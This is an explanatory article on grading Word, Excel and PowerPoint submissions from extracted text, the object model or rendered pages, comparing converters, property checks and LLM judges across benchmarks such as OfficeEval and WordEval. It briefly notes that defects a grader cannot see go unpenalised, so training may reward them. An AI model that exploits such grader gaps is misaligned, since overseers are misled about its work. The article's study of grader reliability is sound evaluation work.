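# Grading Office files from extracted text, the object model or rendered pages

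## What an Office file contains and the three ways a grader can read it

Automated grading of Office files uses a program, called the grader, to decide whether a Word document, Excel workbook or PowerPoint deck meets the requirements of a task. It matters because AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, now submit such files as finished work. The grader is often a language model too. Its verdicts may count towards a benchmark score, which people use to compare agents. They may also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to behave in ways that earn higher grades. A defect that the grader cannot detect does not lower the agent's grade, so training does not discourage it.

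A .docx, .xlsx or .pptx file is a compressed archive of markup. Language models take in text and, in many cases, images, so other software has to turn the file into a form they can read before grading can start. That software can convert the file to plain text, query its internal structure, or render its pages as images. Each method leaves something out, so the choice of method affects the grade.

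### An example submission

Suppose a manager asks an agent for next year's budget, and the agent returns three files.

The workbook, budget.xlsx, has one sheet with three lines: licences at 420,000, staff at 310,000 and travel at 270,000. A total cell below them contains the formula =SUM(B2:B4), which gives 1,000,000. The cells' number format shows thousands, so a person who opens the workbook sees 420, 310, 270 and 1,000 under a heading that gives the unit. The memo, memo.docx, gives the total as 1,000,000, with a footnote that reads "Excludes tax." The deck, options.pptx, has a single slide that compares two ways of spending the money. Option A is in the left column and Option B is in the right, each heading above its cost and main points.

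Nothing is wrong with any of it, so a reliable grader would give it full marks. The figures agree, the footnote prints at the bottom of the page, and no text on the slide overlaps or runs off the edge.

### The package

All three files follow Office Open XML, or OOXML, a family of formats that Microsoft originated. Ecma International first standardised it in 2006 and ISO/IEC approved it in 2008 as ISO/IEC 29500. According to the Library of Congress, in its format description *DOCX Transitional (Office Open XML)*, the standards documents run to more than six thousand pages, but the outer layer is simple. An OOXML file is a ZIP archive, and anyone can look inside by changing the file extension to .zip. The standard's word for the archive is "package", and each file inside it is a "part". The memo's package might look like this:

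```
memo.docx
├── [Content_Types].xml         the content type of each part
├── _rels/
│   └── .rels                   links to the main document and properties
├── docProps/
│   ├── core.xml                title, author, dates
│   └── app.xml                 creating application, page and word counts
└── word/
    ├── document.xml            the body of the memo
    ├── footnotes.xml           "Excludes tax."
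    ├── styles.xml              what "Heading 1" and other styles look like
    ├── theme/
    │   └── theme1.xml          the colour and font scheme
    └── _rels/
        └── document.xml.rels   links from the body to the other parts
```

The text in document.xml sits in nested elements. The body contains paragraphs, and paragraphs contain runs, which are stretches of text with one set of formatting properties. The characters are in a text element inside the run.

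A Word file can contain text outside its body. Microsoft's *Structure of a WordprocessingML document* describes a document as a set of "stories", or regions of content. Only the main story is required, but others include footnotes, endnotes, headers, footers, comments and text boxes. In the memo, document.xml contains the sentence about the total and the footnote's reference mark, but the footnote's two words are in a different part of the file. A program that reads only document.xml therefore misses them.

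A relationship is a small entry in a .rels file that links one part of the package to another, or to something outside it such as a web address. The OpenOffice Wiki's *OOXML/Open Packaging Conventions (OPC)* describes these links as a directed graph and warns that software must consult them to locate certain files. Most applications use conventional names like word/document.xml, but the standard does not require them. A grading script that hard-codes these paths will therefore work on most files but fail on a valid file that uses different ones, and good work could receive a zero.

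Workbooks and decks have the same outer structure but different contents. In an .xlsx file, as the Library of Congress explains in *XLSX Transitional (Office Open XML)*, a folder named xl holds a workbook part and one file for each worksheet. Excel usually keeps text values in a shared list, and the cell holds a pointer to an entry in it, so the word "Licences" may not occur in the worksheet's own file. For decks, Microsoft's *Intro to PresentationML part 1* (2006) describes a hierarchy in which presentations contain slides, slides contain shapes, and shapes contain content. Option A's column is a shape with text, a position and a size. Speaker notes, slide layouts and the slide master (the template that supplies a deck's repeated elements) each have their own parts.

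### What the file stores and what the application computes

The file stores text, formulas, coordinates and references to styles. Much of what a person sees isn't stored in the file, because Word, Excel or PowerPoint works it out when opening it. Programs that do this are called renderers, and they include LibreOffice, a free office suite.

Colour is a simple case. The heading on the budget slide may have no colour value of its own, only a label such as "accent1", which the theme part maps to a particular blue. If someone swaps the theme, the heading can turn green without any edit to the slide.

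Numbers work in a similar way. The total cell in budget.xlsx holds a formula, a reference to a number format and, usually, the last result an application computed, which stays until the next recalculation. The application applies the format to the stored result, 1000000, and displays 1,000, a string that appears nowhere in the cell.

The file records even less about line wrapping. Microsoft's *Break Class* reproduces the standard's definition of a break as a special character that overrides normal line breaking. An author's deliberate line break is therefore in the file, but the renderer calculates ordinary wrapping from the font, type size and page width. The Library of Congress notes that display details can differ where the original fonts are missing. A substitute font with slightly wider letters can push a word onto the next line, and enough such words can push a paragraph onto the next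 page.

Word stores the page breaks that an author inserts. It computes automatic breaks, which happen when a page is full, but also records them in an OOXML element called lastRenderedPageBreak. The standard's text, in docx4java's *lastRenderedPageBreak (Position of Last Calculated Page Break)*, defines this element as the point where a page ended when a paginating application last saved the document. It is meant to let other programs, such as assistive software, use the page positions without doing the layout themselves.

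Counting these markers is a poor way to estimate the number of pages in files that agents produce, though it might work well on a file that Word has just saved. Agents often write Word files with the Python library python-docx, and a comment in its *Source code for docx.text.pagebreak* says that the library never inserts the markers because it has no rendering function. A twelve-page report that an agent builds from scratch with python-docx may therefore contain no markers. The same comment says that the markers' positions can shift with the printer, page size and margins, and that after an edit they stay out of date until Word loads and saves the document again. The page count in docProps/app.xml has the same weakness, because it too was recorded earlier by some application.

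### Three views of the same file

Extracted text is the plain text or markdown that a converter such as Pandoc or Apache Tika produces from the file. It is compact, and any language model can read it. It preserves the wording and usually the order of the paragraphs. Markdown, which adds light marks to plain text, also keeps headings, lists and simple tables. Fonts, colours and positions mostly disappear. How much else survives depends on the converter and its settings, so two graders that both read extracted text may get different content from the same file.

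The object model is the file's contents as a parsing library exposes them. The library opens the package, follows the relationships and turns the XML into objects that code can query, such as paragraphs with styles, shapes with coordinates and cells with formulas. The grader may be a fixed script that checks particular properties or a language model that writes its own queries. The queries return exact values, but only for content stored in the file. Without a renderer, a library can report a text box's width and text but cannot directly determine whether the text fits.

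A page image is a picture of a page, slide or sheet as an application would display or print it. A renderer lays out the file, other software saves the result as an image, and a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, grades the image. This view comes closest to what the recipient would see, including text wrapping, colours and number formats. It omits anything that is not displayed or printed, such as the formulas behind the numbers. It also depends on the grading machine's renderer and fonts, which may differ from the recipient's.

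The table sets out what each view offers for three items in the example submission.

| Item | Extracted text | Object model | Page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workbook total | 1000000 or 1,000, depending on the converter | The formula =SUM(B2:B4), the stored result 1000000 and the number format | 1,000 |
| Memo's footnote | "Excludes tax.", if the converter reads the footnotes part | "Excludes tax.", if the code opens the footnotes part | Small print at the foot of the page |
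| Slide's two options | Two passages, one after the other | Two groups of text with coordinates | Two columns |

A Microsoft team needed all of these views to build a test of how well AI systems read Office files. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) held each slide as extracted text, as structural metadata (shape positions, grouping, animation order, hidden-slide flags) and as a rendered image. For each spreadsheet cell, they recorded the displayed value, the formula and any formatting that carried meaning, such as a fill colour that marks status. They used these versions to check their questions, for example by discarding any question about a chart that a system could answer with the chart removed. They found the separate slide views essential for this, because questions about layout needed the image while questions about speaker notes needed only the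 notes. The benchmark tests question answering, and the models that mark the answers never open the Office file. It shows that the views hold different information, but it does not measure how often a grader of submitted files makes mistakes with each view.

### Criteria, false passes and false fails

Graders commonly work from a rubric, a list of requirements. Each requirement is a criterion, and the grader judges it passed or failed. A rubric for the budget submission could have these six:

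- The workbook's total equals the sum of the three lines.
- The total recalculates when someone changes a line.
- The memo quotes the same total as the workbook.
- The memo states that the figure excludes tax.
- The slide sets the two options side by side.
- All text on the slide is legible.

If the last two criteria were combined, a legible slide with the options stacked vertically would have no clear verdict. Shaik and colleagues split compound items for this reason. They score each "atomic assertion" 0 or 1 and report the share that a system gets right. They also deleted every assertion about the form of an answer, such as whether it used a list, reasoning that a content rubric should not grade presentation. That is reasonable for chat answers, but the presentation of an Office file is often part of what the client asked for. A rubric that left it out would make the choice of view look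 less important than it is.

A false pass is when the grader passes a criterion that the file does not meet, and a false fail is the reverse. The budget submission meets all six criteria, so the only possible error on it is a false fail. One could easily happen, because a grader that receives the body of the memo without its footnotes will find no statement about tax and fail the fourth criterion.

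The same gap in a view can produce either error, depending on what the grader does when evidence is missing. Suppose the manager had also asked for headings in the company's dark blue. Extracted text doesn't include colour, so a grader that gives the agent the benefit of the doubt will pass black headings, and a strict one will fail blue ones. A more capable model would have no more evidence, though it may report that it cannot tell. It can, however, reduce errors of judgement, in which the grader had the evidence but misread it.

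A total score can hide both kinds of error. If a rubric has *n* criteria, and the grader makes *P* false passes and *F* false fails, then

measured score − true score = (*P* − *F*) / *n*.

One false pass and one false fail cancel out, so the benchmark score is correct even though two of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Overall agreement with a human expert can also mislead. If a file meets 95 of 100 criteria, a grader that passes everything agrees with the expert 95 per cent of the time but misses every defect. Separate error rates are more informative. The false-pass rate is the number of false passes divided by the number of criteria the file does not meet, which is 100 per cent here. The false-fail rate is the number of false fails divided by the number of criteria the file meets, which is zero.

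Both definitions depend on there being a fact about whether the file meets the criterion. For stored content there usually is one, since the total cell, for example, either contains a formula or doesn't. For computed content, the fact can depend on the application. A memo that the manager wants on one page may fit in Word with the right fonts but run onto a second page in LibreOffice with substitutes. A rubric with such a criterion has to name the application, or two careful graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same file and both be right about the pages they rendered.

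## The case for grading extracted text

Many criteria concern only the words and figures in a file. To decide whether the memo quotes the workbook's total, a grader needs one sentence from the memo and one number from the workbook, and the typeface is irrelevant. Extracted text supplies both exactly. Three of the six criteria for the budget submission can be checked this way: the sum, the matching totals and the tax statement. The other three concern recalculation, side-by-side columns and legibility, which ordinary extracted text cannot settle. The case for text therefore depends on what rubrics usually contain. If most criteria are about content, extracted text gives a grader the evidence for most of its verdicts and takes little work to obtain.

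Text is also easy to search. A script can look for "Excludes tax" in every submitted memo and pass a model only the paragraphs around each match. The same search can fail on the raw markup because Word may split a phrase into several runs after an edit, leaving "Excludes" in one element and "tax" in another. A converter joins the runs. A page image can't be searched until a model or an optical character recognition (OCR) program reads it, and either may misread a digit in small print.

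### From package to text

A converter turns the package into one stream of text. Its developers have to decide which parts it reads, what it writes for each item, and in what order.

Apache Tika, a Java library that extracts text from many file types, lets operators control many of these decisions through settings. According to Tika's *Class OfficeParserConfig*, the library by default reads speaker notes and the text inside drawn shapes but ignores macros. Separate settings control headers, footers and the contents of slide masters.

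Sensible defaults for extracting text depend on how the text will be used. neokapi, whose defaults suit translators, extracts a workbook's shared list of text values. That list contains no numbers, so on that description the text from budget.xlsx would include the labels but not the amounts. That is enough for a translator, but a grader could not check the sum.

The converter then has to choose which value to extract for each item it reads. The workbook's total cell has a formula, a stored result of 1000000 and a displayed value of 1,000. *Format Categories* records that MarkItDown, a Microsoft utility, reads modern workbooks through the Python libraries pandas and openpyxl. Pandas loads stored results, which helps with the budget because the grader can match 1000000 directly to the memo's 1,000,000. A grader given 1,000 would also have to find the heading that gives the unit. But the stored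 result is the wrong evidence for a criterion about what the manager sees on opening the sheet.

Dates raise the same problem. Excel stores 1 January 2027 as the number 46388 and uses the cell's format to display it as a date. Tika lets the operator override the workbook's date formats, such as by replacing mm/dd/yy with yyyy-mm-dd. The grader then doesn't have to guess whether 03/04/27 is in March or April, but can no longer see that the agent chose an ambiguous format.

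Reading order is easiest to determine in a Word document, whose body lists its paragraphs in sequence, and in a worksheet, which has rows. A slide has only shapes at coordinates, so the converter needs a rule for ordering them. office_oxide, a Rust library, sorts shapes from top to bottom and then from left to right. This rule puts Option A before Option B on options.pptx, where each column is a single shape, but it can fail on busier slides.

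### The memo as markdown

Suppose the memo opens with a heading and lists the three budget lines in a table. A converter that reads the footnotes part could produce this:

```
# Budget for next year

The total for next year is 1,000,000.[^1]

| Line     | Amount  |
|----------|---------|
| Licences | 420,000 |
| Staff    | 310,000 |
| Travel   | 270,000 |

[^1]: Excludes tax.
```

The hash sign comes from the paragraph's style, which is Heading 1 in document.xml. The vertical bars replace the table's nested row and cell elements. The converter turned the footnote's reference mark in the body into `[^1]` and put the two words from footnotes.xml at the end under the same label. A model that receives these lines can match the tax statement to the total rather than to, say, the travel line, and it can add up the amounts.

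The footnote labels are part of Pandoc's extended markdown. A converter without footnote notation might put the note in brackets, append it as a loose paragraph or drop it.

### Four converters

Pandoc, Docling and MarkItDown all pass a Word file through an intermediate form, and each loses whatever that form cannot hold. Pandoc's *Description* explains that the program parses a source file into a tree of document elements, then converts the tree into the target format. The tree can hold headings, lists, tables and footnotes, but not details such as margin size. Pandoc's developers warn that complex tables may not fit it, and that users should expect losses when converting from a format more expressive than Pandoc's own markdown. Word is such a format, since its formatting goes well beyond that markdown.

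Docling uses a broader intermediate form, the DoclingDocument, which it can export to markdown, HTML or a JSON file that preserves the structure. *Docling* (2025), the paper that introduces the toolkit, says conversion is difficult because formats are varied and weakly standardised, and because print-oriented formats discard structure.

 The authors' third reason applies to PDFs more than to Office files, which keep their structure in the markup.

 

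Docling's feature list mentions page layout and reading order under PDF, where the software has to infer them from positions on the page. Docling's *Supported formats* also lists Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, but the PDF analysis may not apply to slides.

MarkItDown converts Word files to HTML and then to markdown, according to MarkItDown's *office documents*. Its developers built it to feed text-analysis tools, with a focus on headings, lists, tables and links, and they caution that it may not be the best choice for high-fidelity copies that people will read. A grader that checks content is a text-analysis tool, so this warning does little to weaken the case for text, but it matters a good deal for a criterion about how the document looks. Real Python's *Python MarkItDown* recommends Pandoc for complex layouts and rich formatting, but Pandoc will not preserve margins and fonts either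 if the output is still markdown.

Excel doesn't have to record empty rows, and by default Tika writes only the rows that the file defines. According to Tika's documentation, this avoids long stretches of blank lines, but "layout isn't preserved". A table that starts at row 40 may seem to directly follow a note in row 3.

The four also differ in what they cover in each format:

| Converter | Word | PowerPoint | Excel |
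|---|---|---|---|
| MarkItDown | Headings, bold, italics and tables | Slides, charts and notes | Multiple sheets |
| Pandoc | Structure without formatting details | Accepted since version 3.8.3 | Accepted since version 3.8.3 |
| Apache Tika | Text in shapes by default; headers and footers by a switch | Notes by default; slide masters by a switch | Text in shapes by default; undefined rows left out |
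| Docling | Converted to a DoclingDocument | Converted to a DoclingDocument | Converted to a DoclingDocument |

MacFarlane announced Pandoc's support for decks and workbooks in *ANN* on 1 December 2025. Docling makes each slide in a deck a page and keeps speaker notes under the label "furniture", which separates them from the slide's own text.

Converter defaults also change between versions. Some Word files hold two copies of a text box, a modern one and a simpler fallback for old software. Tika 4 reads the modern copy, while earlier versions read the fallback. An upgrade could therefore change the grade for the same file, so a benchmark that uses extracted text should fix the converter's version and settings. Every grader can then receive the same input. Shaik and colleagues offer a shared Tika extraction so that models without their own file handling can take the Office comprehension test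 on equal terms.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) measured ten widely used extractors and found that extracted text can differ from what Office applications display. No converter removes this difference completely.

### Cost and length

Extracting text requires a parser and usually takes a fraction of a second. Rendering pages requires a renderer and fonts, and it produces one image per page that the model has to process.

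Models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. An eighty-page report with 500 words per page has 40,000 words, or about 53,000 tokens by the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token. A model that accepts a few hundred thousand tokens can take the whole report, the task and the rubric in one prompt. It can then detect conflicting figures on pages 4 and 71, which a grader reading the report in batches might miss.

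How many tokens extracted text saves over images depends on the page. Many models set an image's token count by its size in pixels, regardless of content. A slide with forty words takes about 53 tokens as text, but as an image it takes as many as a crowded slide of the same size. The saving is smaller on a dense contract page. Large workbooks weaken the case for text because 50,000 filled cells at four tokens each come to 200,000 tokens, and the grader may have to search or sample the text instead of reading it all.

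Any difference in token count grows each time the grader rereads the file. If a grader judges each criterion in a separate call, a rubric with *n* criteria and a file of *T* tokens require about *nT* tokens of input. Four criteria on the eighty-page report need about 212,000. Providers may charge less for input they have recently processed, which reduces the effect. In reinforcement learning the grader also has to score every attempt the agent makes, so the number of tokens per reading matters even more.

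### How APEX-Agents passes files to its judge

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark at this scale, with 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Eight agents attempted each task eight times, and a judge model graded each criterion separately, which produced about 125,000 verdicts.

When an agent submits a file, the Reducto service extracts its content. Before the judge runs, another model picks out the item to grade, such as a particular spreadsheet or a message to the user. The judge then receives the task prompt, the agent's output, a log of the agent's changes and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. The listed inputs do not include page images. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) uses a judge derived from the same system, which also grades from the task, the final response and the changes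 to files.

Software can compare two versions of extracted text line by line and list the changes. This is useful for the 19 APEX-Agents tasks that ask for an edit to an existing file. If an agent had to correct one clause in a long contract, for example, the judge can read the changed lines and check that the agent left the rest of the text alone.

To test the judge, experts labelled 747 outcomes without seeing its verdicts. Its verdicts matched 98.5 per cent of their labels. The judge passed 7 of the 535 criteria that the experts marked as unmet, a false-pass rate of 1.3 per cent, and failed 4 of the 212 that they marked as met, a false-fail rate of 1.9 per cent.

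These are good results for a judge of content, but they are weaker evidence about Office files than the setting suggests. Only 58 of the 480 tasks require a file, and the other 422 require a message. If the experts' sample of 60 tasks had the same mix, about seven involved a file, which gives roughly 90 of the 747 labels. Anywhere from none to all of the eleven errors could be among those 90, so the error rate on files could be anywhere from zero to 12 per cent. Only six tasks in the whole benchmark involve slides.

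A second check, more relevant to extraction, used the model answers that the experts had written for every task in the requested format. The judge passed all 480 on every criterion. Since these answers meet their rubrics, any fail would have been an error, so nothing that extraction removed from the files caused a false fail. However, the check could not reveal false passes, and files that agents build with code may convert less cleanly than files that professionals make in Word or Excel.

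Agents scored lower on the tasks that required a file, by 4.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. The most likely explanation is that producing a correct file is harder than writing a message, but false fails caused by extraction would also widen the gap.

### Removing image viewing from the agent

A Google DeepMind experiment appears to strongly favour text. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, measured how much an agent's work suffered without its tool for viewing images. The agent, which ran on Gemini 4 Carbon, could still run code, search the web, parse files and use OCR. It attempted professional tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark that covers 44 occupations, and MKA, a new benchmark of 200 tasks that depend on blueprints, radiographs, maps and other visual material.

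| | GDPval | MKA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score without image viewing | +0.08 points | −4.58 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.62 to +0.78 | −5.51 to −3.65 |
| Input tokens, relative to the agent with image viewing | 0.89× | 1.85× |
| Turns, relative to the agent with image viewing | 0.95× | 1.28× |

The score is the share of rubric criteria that the work met, weighted by importance. On GDPval it was 88.1 per cent with image viewing and 88.2 per cent without. Singh and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the fact that the information that matters in GDPval is in spreadsheets and machine-readable text. On MKA, the agent without image viewing tried to compensate with code, including by redrawing parts of images as text characters in its terminal. This recovered some of the geometry in clean technical drawings but failed on photographs and medical images, and scores on the harder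 criteria fell by 34 to 72 points in the cases they describe.

Extracted text does not always save tokens. The agent used slightly fewer tokens with text when the text contained the answer, but when it didn't, the agent used almost twice as much input and still did worse.

The GDPval result is only indirect evidence about graders, because only the agent worked without images. The same grader scored the work in both conditions, and it could render pages as well as inspect the files' internals. The result therefore shows that an agent can do those tasks about as well from text as with images, but not that a grader restricted to text would have given the same scores.

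Agents and graders need different evidence. An agent mostly needs to read its inputs, and it already has the content it is trying to put on the page, whereas a grader has to check what ended up there. For example, an agent might read a set of accounts as text and write a correct summary, but place it in a box that is too small. The agent didn't need images to get the figures right, but the grader may need one to see that the last line is missing.

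Scores could also be equal because GDPval's rubrics contain few criteria about appearance, or because this agent lays out files competently without looking at them. A text-only grader might do well on the benchmark in the first case, but in the second it might do well only until it had to grade an agent with poorer layout. A direct test would grade the same submitted files once from text and once with page images, then compare both sets of verdicts with those of experts who opened the files.

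## The case for checking the file's object model

Extracted text gives a grader the words in a file but little about how the agent built it. Suppose two agents submit the same budget memo. One applies the Heading 1 style to the title. The other leaves the title as an ordinary paragraph and makes it large and bold to match. The printed pages are identical, but only the first title appears in Word's navigation pane and in an automatic table of contents. A grader that sees only page images would miss this difference, but a program can detect it by reading the title's style, and it gets the same answer every time.

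*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Word editing tasks, gives the example of an agent that types bullet characters instead of creating a list. If an agent types the numbers of a numbered list in the same way, they won't update when someone inserts an item. A markdown converter may preserve the difference between typed characters and a real list, but it loses many other differences.

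A native chart updates when someone edits its data, but a pasted picture of a chart does not. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which describes training tasks for agents that operate a computer, includes a reward function that uses openpyxl to list the charts on a sheet and check their type, data range, title and axis labels. A pasted picture isn't in that list, so it would get no reward.

Some requirements concern what the agent should leave alone. If the manager asks for a new travel figure, the other worksheets should stay unchanged, including hidden ones that a page image would not show. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a document-editing benchmark, includes checks that protected styles and unmodified worksheets are intact.

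Most of these checks run quickly and use no model tokens, a saving that matters most in reinforcement learning.

### Reading properties with Python libraries

python-docx lists a Word file's paragraphs (leaving out text in tables) with their styles and runs. python-pptx lists the shapes on each slide and reports whether a shape holds a native chart. openpyxl gives each cell's value or formula, number format, font and fill.

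The heading check takes a few lines:

```python
from docx import Document

memo = Document("memo.docx")
passed = any(
    p.text.strip() == "Budget for next year"
    and p.style.name == "Heading 1"
    for p in memo.paragraphs
)
```

The result is True for the first memo and False for the second, where the title's style is Normal and its large bold type comes from formatting applied directly to the run.

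The code compares the style's name, not its internal identifier. python-docx's *Understanding Styles* recommends this because Word generates the identifier, usually from the style's name in the user's language, and may change it when it saves the file. A check for the identifier "Heading1" could therefore fail a good memo written in a German copy of Word.

A title can also refer to a paragraph style that the file doesn't define. Word ignores the reference without reporting an error, so the title looks like ordinary text. A check that searches the raw XML would find the reference and pass the title, but python-docx reports the default style.

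*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that gather and present information, has many criteria of this kind. For example, lecture titles must use Heading 3, column titles must be bold, and event names must be at least 20 points.

A new file may meet some requirements before the agent does anything. LibreOffice, for example, gives every saved workbook a page size. One reward function in *CUA-Gym* treats such defaults as preconditions and awards no points for them, so an agent can't earn credit by saving an untouched file.

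### OfficeEval

Marking Office files by program predates AI agents. China's National Computer Rank Examination, which has assessed more than 110 million people, includes practical Office tasks with scoring rules that software can apply. In *Mind the Gap*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 200 of these tasks into a benchmark called OfficeEval, with 66 tasks in Word, 65 in Excel and 69 in PowerPoint, and 7,118 criteria in total.

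Each task includes an input file and instructions for roughly 5 to 15 operations. One Word task, which has 71 criteria, requires a 16-point title, 18.4 by 26 cm paper and table rows 0.6 cm high, among other things.

An XML scoring file accompanies each task. Every criterion in it gives a property to check, an expected value, a comparison operator and a number of points. One criterion finds a particular phrase in a Word file, checks that its font equals "华文新魏", and awards 0.8 points for a match. A similar rule for the budget memo might look like this, with invented element names:

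```xml
<criterion points="0.8">
  <find text="Budget for next year"/>
  <check property="style" operator="equals" value="Heading 1"/>
</criterion>
```

The scoring program reads most properties with Microsoft's Open XML SDK, a library for parsing Office files. For certain charts and complex formatting, it queries Office through COM, a Windows interface that lets one program control another. The program adds up the points, to a maximum of 100 per task, and reports a pass or fail for each criterion. The same file gets the same score as long as the Windows and Office versions, fonts and regional settings don't change.

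Lv and colleagues had seven models each write one Python program per task, which the models could not run or correct. They also tested two coding agents that could run and repair their code and control Office directly.

| Model or agent | Average score out of 100 | Tasks on which the code ran |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 68.8 | 99.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.0 | 98.0% |
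| Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt | 36.6 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 36.2 | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 16.3 | 29.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6, one attempt | 9.4 | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one attempt | 3.9 | 15.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5, one attempt | 3.5 | 9.8% |
| Grok-4.1-fast, one attempt | 2.8 | 2.2% |

Crashes account for about half of the points Claude Opus 4.7 lost in its single attempts. Codex rarely crashed, and most of the points it lost were for details such as style names, colour values and units. It scored 82.2 in Excel, 67.0 in PowerPoint and 57.4 in Word. Human candidates need 60 to pass, but their exam also includes multiple-choice questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Translating the tasks into English raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt score only to 40.0, so the Chinese instructions were not its main difficulty.

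Newer models do better on similar work. Claude Opus 5 passed 87.1 per cent of the cases in WordEval, although most of those cases require a single edit.

Lv and colleagues tested the scoring program on 200 solutions that exam candidates had shared online. The solutions averaged 95.5, and 89 earned full marks. The researchers inspected the lowest-scoring ones and found a real mistake behind every deduction they examined. This suggests false fails are rare on the candidates' files. As with the expert answers in APEX-Agents, the test is weaker evidence about files that agents build with code, and it provides little evidence about false passes.

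The exam suits property checks unusually well because its instructions give exact values. A program can easily confirm that a table row is 0.6 cm high, but it has no value to check when a manager asks for "a clear memo". Someone also has to write the rules, which average 36 per task in OfficeEval. The exam had already supplied these, but the developers of a new benchmark would have to write or generate their own.

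### How often property checks are wrong

Park and colleagues used a program to generate the checks for each of WordEval's 642 cases. The program builds an input document, makes the requested edit in Word to produce a reference document, and records which properties to compare. Another program opens the agent's file in Word, reads those properties from Word's object model, and checks that specified parts of the document haven't changed.

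They compared this method's verdicts with human judgements of documents that agents had produced. Three people opened each document in Word and judged whether the agent had carried out the instruction. After removing files that were damaged or had no majority verdict, the researchers had 258 documents, of which the majority passed 167 and failed 91. They tested four other graders on the same set:

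| Grader | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Property check in Word | 5.5% | 16.8% |
| Word's document comparison | 2.2% | 59.9% |
| Image similarity of at least 0.99 | 45.1% | 16.2% |
| Image similarity of at least 0.999 | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| Agent judge (GPT-6 Astra) | 12.1% | 12.0% |

Image similarity compares the submitted pages with the reference pages numerically. The looser threshold passed 41 of the 91 bad documents, and in one case the stricter threshold passed a document with the wrong header style. These results show the weakness of comparing pixels, but a vision-language model given the same pages might do better.

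The property check was wrong on 33 documents and the agent judge on 31. The check passed fewer bad documents (5, compared with the judge's 11) but failed more good ones. That may be a reasonable tradeoff in training, where a false pass rewards the agent for a defect. However, the comparison favours the check, because the judge did not have the reference document and the human verdicts already reflected the view that structure matters. The evaluators' instructions warned that a flat image hides differences such as a real footnote versus a typed superscript.

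Three people who did the same 642 tasks in Word averaged 82.8 per cent. Because the check has a false-fail rate of 16.8 per cent, some of their apparent failures may have been correct edits that it rejected.

Jiang and colleagues found fewer errors in their checks of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, which matched a human reviewer on 122 of 128 decisions, with three false passes and three false fails. In a second test, they introduced 180 faults, such as wrong content or broken structure, into files that had passed, and the checks caught 174. Planting faults tests directly for false passes, but these faults may resemble the ones the developers had in mind when they wrote the checks. Also, only one person reviewed the 128 decisions.

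### Different markup with the same appearance

Office formats allow several ways to produce the same result, and an exact check may accept only one. Suppose the manager wants the memo's title in bold. The agent could apply bold to the run or use a style that is already bold. A naive check would test whether `run.bold` is True. If the title gets its bold from Heading 1, python-docx returns None, which means "inherit" according to the library's guide (Debian's *styles-using.rst*), so a correct memo fails the check.

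The solution is to find where the value comes from. A Word style can inherit from another style, which can inherit from a third, and so on to any depth. A style with no parent takes its properties from the document's defaults. This function follows the chain:

```python
def is_bold(run, paragraph):
    if run.bold is not None:
        return run.bold
    style = paragraph.style
    while style is not None:
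        if style.font.bold is not None:
            return style.font.bold
        style = style.base_style
    return False
```

It returns True for a title in Heading 1 or in a custom style based on Heading 1. It still omits character styles, which apply to stretches of text within a paragraph, and the document's defaults. Character styles are harder to account for because Word treats bold as a toggle, so text with a bold character style inside a bold paragraph style is not bold.

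A grader can avoid reproducing these rules by reading values from Word's object model, which returns them with inheritance already applied. Park and colleagues do this and still had a false-fail rate of 16.8 per cent, so resolving inherited values does not eliminate false fails. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 5 inserted an invisible character into the equations sin *x* and ln *x*. The equations looked the same, but the check failed them because the stored text no longer matched the reference.

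Another remedy is to accept alternatives. Jiang and colleagues check only the properties that matter to the task and the key words that the text must contain, instead of comparing whole files. The developer then has to decide which differences matter for each request. In OfficeEval, some tasks named a built-in three-column Word footer, but Claude Opus 4.7 built a footer by hand. Failing it was right because the instructions named the template. If they had asked only for a footer in three parts, the same verdict would have been a false fail. A check can also be too lenient. If it accepts any large bold paragraph as a heading, it passes the second agent's memo. Reading the style was meant to prevent this error.

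Agents may also have lost some points in OfficeEval for using equivalent markup. Among the errors of detail that Lv and colleagues identified in Codex's work, wrong or missing OOXML properties made up 25.8 per cent of the weighted loss, the largest share. The researchers classified these errors mainly from the scoring program's output and describe the results as diagnostic, not as a full manual audit. A human reviewer would have to open the files to find out how many looked and worked as the task required.

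### Theme colours and other gaps in the libraries

A parsing library may not expose a property in the form needed to check a criterion. Suppose the manager wants the budget's header row in the company's dark blue, and the agent picks that colour from the company's theme. The cell then stores a reference to the theme instead of a colour value. In the mailing-list thread *how to translate theme color to an RGB value* (2015), a user read such a colour with openpyxl and got theme number 6 with a tint of about 0.4. The field for the RGB value (the amounts of red, green and blue) contained only a message about data types. A check that compares this field with the company's blue would fail a correct header.

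The missing colour is elsewhere in the package. Theme number 6 is the third accent colour in the theme part. Quantargo's *xlsx_color_theme* documents a function for the R language that returns a workbook's theme colours with their RGB values. The grader then has to apply the tint, which changes the colour's lightness. If *L* is the original lightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and *t* is a positive tint, the new lightness is

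*L*′ = *L*(1 − *t*) + *t*.

A colour with lightness 0.5 and a tint of 0.4 has a final lightness of 0.7. A negative tint darkens the colour according to the formula *L*′ = *L*(1 + *t*).

Sometimes the grader doesn't need the RGB value. If the header must follow the company's theme, a theme reference is better evidence than a matching blue, because a colour set by reference changes with the theme. A criterion in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* requires certain columns to share a background colour. If they all use the same theme number and tint, a program can confirm this without converting them to RGB. However, a program that compares only those two values could fail a correct sheet if one column stored the same colour as RGB.

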